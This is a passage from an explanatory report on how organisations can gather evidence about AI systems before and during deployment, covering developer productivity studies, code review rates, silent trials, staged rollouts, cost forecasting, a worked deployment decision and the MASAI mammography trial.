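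The developers don't seem to have cheated by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the typical change got larger. The gains also grew with months of use, so a company that measured them after a few weeks would have underestimated them. As in METR's first experiment, AI helped less with old code. Its estimated effect was 44% in newer projects and 12% in older ones, and the 12% could have been due to chance.

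The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. This is encouraging, but the company was also looking less carefully:

| Share of code changes with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of changes had more than tripled, so roughly nine times as many went without any human review. Developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, so a flat reversal rate could mean the code was as good as before or that people were finding fewer of its faults. He and colleagues also checked whether developers needed to fix bugs soon after submitting AI-written changes, and found no sign that they did. They conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but neither measure would detect code that works today but will be hard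 to maintain in two years.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites less reassuring figures from Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. Among 22,000 developers, individual output had grown by May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. Developers producing more code could partly explain the rise in bugs per developer, but not the rise in incidents per change.

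Reduced review may also reflect who uses the tools as much as the tools themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Changes with traces of AI use were typically about 8 percentage points less likely than other changes to get a human review. The gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted. Among heavily automated contributors, the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use.

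#### From code to products

Even good code is worth little to a company until somebody uses it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. For developers who adopted the full range of AI tools, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%.

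Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because someone still has to review the changes and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code coming in and the human effort needed at the next stage, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for that effort. If the two initially matter equally, the output of a stage is:

(½ × code^−3 + ½ × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

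Code and human effort both start at 1, so output does too. If code increases tenfold and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 26%, and even unlimited code would add almost nothing more. A manager who sees the tenfold increase on a dashboard could easily expect a much larger gain in output.

The study also covers four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study leaves out software that companies write for internal use, such as a small tool for six accountants, which can be valuable even if it is never released.

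### When experience does correct beliefs

People do learn how good a system is when they quickly see whether it was right. A programmer whose code won't run finds out in seconds. Weather forecasters are known for being well calibrated about rain, and they find out every day whether it rained. At Commonwealth Bank, staff could tell within weeks that the voice bot hadn't reduced their workload, because calls kept coming in.

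Large effects are also easier to notice than small ones. Epoch AI used AI models to estimate how long an experienced developer would need to reproduce the work in OpenAI's public Codex project without AI. On a small but growing share of the days they contributed, people produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours. Someone who regularly does three days' work in one can tell that the tool helps without a randomized trial, though a trial might be needed to tell whether a tool saves or wastes 10% of a person's time.

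A single visible failure may not have a lasting effect. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) found that people trusted an automated car less after it malfunctioned or made them take over, but that their trust recovered as it drove on without errors. Recovered trust is sensible if the fault was rare, but dangerous if the user can't see later errors, because the system will then seem reliable even while it is failing.

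In some work, people get feedback on only one kind of decision. A bank that follows an AI system's advice to refuse a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. If the system is too strict, the bank sees only that the loans it made are doing well. Qi and Wang cite a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are, partly because they don't try the alternatives.

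Skeptics can get stuck in the same way, because algorithm aversion may keep them from seeing a system improve. An accountant who gave up on chatbots in 2024 because one couldn't add up a column of figures, and who hasn't used one in the two years since, doesn't know what current models can do. The accountant would only have to try the same column again to find out. The bank can correct its mistake by keeping a record of outcomes and approving a few applicants whom the system would refuse.

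## Ways to get better evidence before deploying

A buyer who has seen a good demonstration can learn a lot more by asking for a second one that uses the buyer's own inputs. A law firm could bring thirty of its contracts, some badly scanned, and watch the system work through all of them. The vendor then can't select the inputs or rehearse with them, and the firm has less need to generalize because it has seen the system handle the firm's documents.

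### Tests the buyer controls

To test the system properly, the firm should draw contracts at random from its recent files, since staff who pick them by hand may leave out the messy ones. The vendor should not see the chosen contracts before the test. Working out the right answers takes the most time. If a lawyer needs half an hour per contract, 200 contracts take 100 hours.

In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, showed why new inputs matter. They wrote more than a thousand school math problems to match a popular public benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, probably because they had partly memorized the old ones. The leading models did about equally well on both, so a vendor's published score may reflect real ability, but a buyer can't tell without testing the system on unpublished problems. The buyer also has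 to keep those problems secret afterwards. If the system runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives every input, so the contract should forbid the vendor from training on the inputs.

The firm should write down what counts as a pass before it sees any results. Otherwise an enthusiastic sponsor can decide afterwards that the failures were unimportant, or a skeptic can raise the standard after the system meets it. This takes almost no effort, and the best evidence that it helps comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the trials published before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit. Of those published after 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

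Repeating each input, rewording it and making tools fail on purpose, as Rabanser and colleagues did, can reveal the unreliability that a single run hides. However, repeats are a poor substitute for variety. If a buyer runs n requests m times each, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same request, the runs are worth this many separate requests for estimating the average success rate:

n × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

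If a buyer runs 400 requests five times each, and the results of runs of the same request have a correlation of 0.8, the buyer pays for 2,000 runs but learns about as much as from running 476 different requests once. The buyer would usually do better to run most requests once and repeat only about 50 to find out what triggers the failures.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases, but staff don't see its output. This tests it on the cases the organization actually receives, and nobody is harmed if it fails.

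*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. The researchers had built a model to predict from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. It scored 0.90 on data held back from the original set, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on new patients without telling the doctors what it predicted. Its score fell to 0.50 because it flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

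The researchers first suspected that the low score came from a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the problem on the right side. But adjusting for age and side never raised the score above 0.57. The main cause was the file format, since the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to 0.85. After retraining, the model scored 0.91 in a second silent trial with 202 patients.

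A presenter using the old images could have given a flawless demonstration of a model that was useless in the clinic. But someone who saw only the 0.50 result would have been wrong to give up on the model, because the fix was simple. The second trial also showed that the model was useful for ruling out surgery. At the chosen setting, it caught 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery and wrongly flagged 46% of the others. At those rates, only about one in five flagged kidneys needed surgery, but more than 99% of the kidneys it cleared did not.

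Hospitals have little agreed guidance on how to run silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a worldwide review found that methods and measures varied widely. Another review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found little direct evidence on how organizations monitor models in routine use or retire them. A silent trial also can't show how staff will react to the output or reveal automation bias.

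### Staged rollout

A staged rollout gives the system a small share of the real work first, then more if it does well. Choosing that share at random avoids the bias of the pilots described earlier, and the remaining work provides a comparison. The organization sets a threshold in advance at which it will stop and return to the old process.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the update had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 1% of those computers and waited two hours, it would have crashed about 85,000. The company has since begun releasing such updates in stages.

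Staging delays some of the savings, and the organization has to keep enough staff to resume the work. INFORMS's *AI That Actually Ships* (2026), a practitioner's opinion piece, recommends rehearsing how staff would take the work back and naming a person responsible for the system after launch. The advice is sensible, but the article includes no data to support it.

Frequent checks will sometimes stop a good system by chance. A statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm if someone looks at the accumulating data five times. That risk is acceptable if a false alarm only means a week's pause.

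Checks can fail if reviewers stop paying attention. An organization can measure this by planting known errors. If reviewers catch 10 of 40 planted errors, they are probably missing about three-quarters of the real ones too.

### Correcting the plan

These tests measure the system, not the work of installing it, so they won't fix an optimistic budget. For that, planners can use reference class forecasting, in which they look at how far similar past projects missed their estimates and apply that range of errors to the new estimate.

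For software, a company can start with the curve that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to IT projects. It implies that the company would need 3.6 times its estimate to be 95% sure of covering the cost. A project estimated at $1 million will most likely cost about that much, but a company that couldn't survive a $3.6 million bill should make the project smaller or split it up.

In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared reference class forecasting with standard methods on real projects and found it the most accurate for both cost and time. Its forecasts can still be far too low. In 2004, planners used it for a proposed Edinburgh tram line that promoters expected to cost £320 million, including an allowance for risk. With this method, the planners estimated only a 20% chance that the line would cost more than £400 million. Edinburgh eventually built a somewhat different route for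 £776 million.

The forecast takes little work, but the data may be hard to get, and a planner who wants a low estimate can choose past projects that produce one. Relying on old projects may also make the forecast too pessimistic now that AI writes much of the code.

A premortem takes even less effort. The psychologist Gary Klein proposed that a team imagine its project has already failed and each member write down why. Because everyone then has permission to mention problems, people who would normally keep quiet may be more willing to pass on bad news.

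Supporters of premortems often claim that they make people 30% better at identifying the causes of future outcomes. The claim comes from a 1989 study in which Deborah Mitchell and colleagues found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain. They didn't test whether the reasons were right. In a 2010 experiment, Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 students evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced the students' confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons or criticizing it did. Lower confidence helps an overconfident team but would hurt one that is already too skeptical. A premortem takes an hour, so it's probably worth doing, mainly for the list of things to test.

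### A firm with 10,000 requests a month

Suppose a firm handles 10,000 customer requests a month and has watched an AI system correctly answer 20 requests chosen by the vendor. Even if those 20 had been chosen at random, the firm couldn't have ruled out about 1,400 wrong answers a month.

The firm should first work out what error rate it can afford. Suppose the system saves $4 per request, a wrong answer costs $50 on average in repeat calls, refunds and lost customers, and the firm's staff get 3% of requests wrong. If the system's error rate is e, the monthly gain in dollars is:

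10,000 × [4 − 50 × (e − 0.03)]

The firm breaks even at an error rate of 11%, so the system can be worth having even if it makes three times as many mistakes as the staff.

The firm then draws 400 requests at random from the past three months and runs the system on them without sending any replies. Graders judge the system's answers and the staff's answers mixed together, without knowing which are which. This also checks the 3% figure. Suppose grading costs $4,000 and the whole test takes two weeks. Before it starts, the firm adopts this rule:

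| Wrong answers out of 400 | Decision |
|---|---|
| 33 or fewer | Deploy in stages |
| 34 to 55 | Test 400 more, then deploy if fewer than 88 of all 800 are wrong |
| 56 or more | Stop, and test again when there is a better version |

A test of 400 requests separates good systems from bad ones quite well:

| True error rate | Monthly gain | Chance of "deploy" | Chance of "test more" | Chance of "stop" |
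|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $30,000 | over 99% | under 1% | almost 0% |
| 8% | $15,000 | 62% | 38% | almost 0% |
| 11% | $0 | 4% | 92% | 4% |
| 14% | −$15,000 | almost 0% | 48% | 52% |
| 20% | −$45,000 | almost 0% | under 1% | over 99% |

With only 100 requests and the same standard of proof, a system with a 5% error rate would miss outright approval almost 40% of the time. Testing more than 400 requests would mostly help with systems close to the break-even point, where a wrong decision does little harm, so the rule allows only one extension.

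Waiting has a cost too. Suppose the firm thinks the system is equally likely to have an error rate of 5% or 20%. Over the first year, its options compare like this:

| What the firm does | Result if the rate is 5% | Result if it is 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploys now and never notices a bad system | $360,000 | −$540,000 | −$90,000 |
| Deploys now and removes a bad system after a month | $360,000 | −$45,000 | $157,500 |
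| Tests for two weeks first | $341,000 | −$4,000 | $168,500 |
| Tests for three months first | $266,000 | −$4,000 | $131,000 |

The two-week test is the best option, but a three-month test is worse than deploying immediately and watching closely. In this example, a test is worth running only if it takes less than about five weeks. Deploying without watching is by far the worst option, and a firm may do this if the demonstration has convinced it that the system works.

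If the system passes, the firm gives it a random 10% of requests and has people check 200 of its answers each week. If 22 or more are wrong, the firm returns the work to staff. A system with a 5% error rate would reach that threshold in less than one week in a thousand, while one with a 20% error rate would almost certainly reach it in the first week. After two weeks below the threshold, the firm raises the system's share of requests to 50%, and then to 100%.

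All of this assumes that a mistake costs no more than $50 to fix. Some mistakes are much worse, such as sending one customer's medical details to another. Even if the test finds no such errors in 400 requests, the true rate could still be 0.75%, or 75 a month. However well the system scores on everything else, the firm should either not give it access to medical details or have a person approve each reply that contains them.

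### A randomized trial of 100,000 women

Swedish researchers gathered much stronger evidence before recommending AI for breast screening. In most European programs, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women at four Swedish sites to this standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms, and two read the highest-risk ones.

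The women were screened between April 2021 and December 2022. The researchers planned several analyses in advance, beginning with a safety check on the first 80,033 women. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, screening with AI had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women by then, compared with 5.1 without it. The difference could have been due to chance, so the researchers treated it only as evidence that detection hadn't got worse.

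ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the full results, which appeared in The Lancet in January 2026:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found in the two years after screening | 82 | 93 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

AI support also cut the number of readings by radiologists by 44%. The trial's most important outcome was the number of cancers that appear between screenings, which tend to be more dangerous. ecancer reports that AI reduced these cancers by 12%, but the trial didn't prove this. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026). The researchers set out to show that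 AI support was not meaningfully worse, and they succeeded. To have a good chance of confirming a true 12% reduction, they would have needed well over half a million women in each group.

The trial did show that screening caught a larger share of all the cancers with AI, 80.5% compared with 73.8% without it. This increase is hard to interpret because screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have surfaced after those two years, or perhaps never. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. The panel takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than unnecessary diagnoses. Results from the women's next screenings should help settle the question.

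Local testing is still necessary, even after a trial this good. The trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled studies of AI systems working alone and found an average score of 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, but the score in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96.

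Few medical AI products have comparable evidence. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that researchers could find evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only 3 of the 1,357 AI devices that US regulators had authorized.

### What procurement rules require

The US government's rules for buying AI include several of these remedies. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, applies to contracts that agencies put out for bids from about the end of that September. It tells agencies to seek demonstrations in conditions close to real use, including on their own networks, where practicable. Agencies must also test proposed systems before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable". For independent evaluations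 under the contract, they must use data they have defined themselves, which should resemble real data and be inaccessible to the vendor.

OMB also encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or go back to the old one if the new one falls short. Agencies should decide in advance, where practicable, what would make them stop using a system. But a hurried agency can easily use "where practicable" to skip this step. The rules also exempt national security systems and ordinary commercial products that contain some AI.

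Federal agencies face stricter duties for "high-impact" AI, which means AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. They must test it before deployment and assess its likely effects. Small, short pilots are exempt, which is reasonable as long as a pilot doesn't quietly become permanent. The reach of these duties also depends on which uses count as high-impact. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that using AI to help evaluate job applicants probably doesn't count, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

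The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, added a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government can run its own automated assessments of a language model and suspend it at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that worsens the model's performance or truthfulness. This reporting requirement may not catch every problem, because an update can improve a model overall and still break one agency's use of it without the contractor knowing.

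The European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to test them before sale against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the systems affected. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay was partly to give companies time to get the technical standards they need to comply.

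Even then, the duty to test before sale will fall on the maker, who can't know what a particular buyer's work looks like. Most customer service systems aren't high-risk under the Act. For a private firm like the one with 10,000 requests, testing will usually be voluntary.

### When less testing is enough

Even when an AI system is updated before its test results come out, the results can still be a useful guide, but nobody can be sure of that without checking. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of its AI system, and full results came out more than three years after the last woman's screening, when version 2.1 already existed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the two on past mammograms. The new version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did no better on those that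 screening had missed. So the trial's results were still a useful guide to the new version.

Language models change faster, but a buyer can reuse the same test. Most of the work goes into choosing the inputs and deciding what a good answer is, and the buyer does that only once. When a mistake is easy to reverse, a quick rerun on 100 requests and a staged release are enough for each new version. When it isn't, as with a system that sets drug doses, a hospital should stay on the tested version until the new one has passed the full test. Saving the test also protects against excessive skepticism, because the buyer can try the successor to a product it rejected with little extra work.

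Small firms may not be able to afford a test. A shop that handles 200 requests a month and saves $4 on each would need five months to recover the cost of a $4,000 test. Instead, the shop can let the system draft replies and have someone read each one before sending it. After a few weeks the owner will know roughly how often the drafts need fixing, and a bad system will at worst waste some time. Small firms can also pool their results through a trade association, and they would learn much more from those results than from a list of one another's purchases.

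A small clinic that wants AI to read scans without a doctor is in a harder position because it can't run a trial like MASAI and can't undo the harm of a missed cancer. It has to rely on published trials and a small local check. If no good trial exists, it should keep a doctor reading the scans.

The objection that waiting can be worse than making a mistake is often correct, as in the worked example. For many everyday uses, such as drafting emails or searching internal documents, a firm can try the system now and quickly stop using it if it doesn't work well.

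When using an AI system can do irreversible harm, delaying it can too. If AI support finds 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, each year of delay in a program that screens a million women a year means that about 1,400 cancers are found later, some of which will be harder to treat. A randomized rollout reduces this harm because half of the women get the new system immediately, and comparing them with the other half shows whether it is better.
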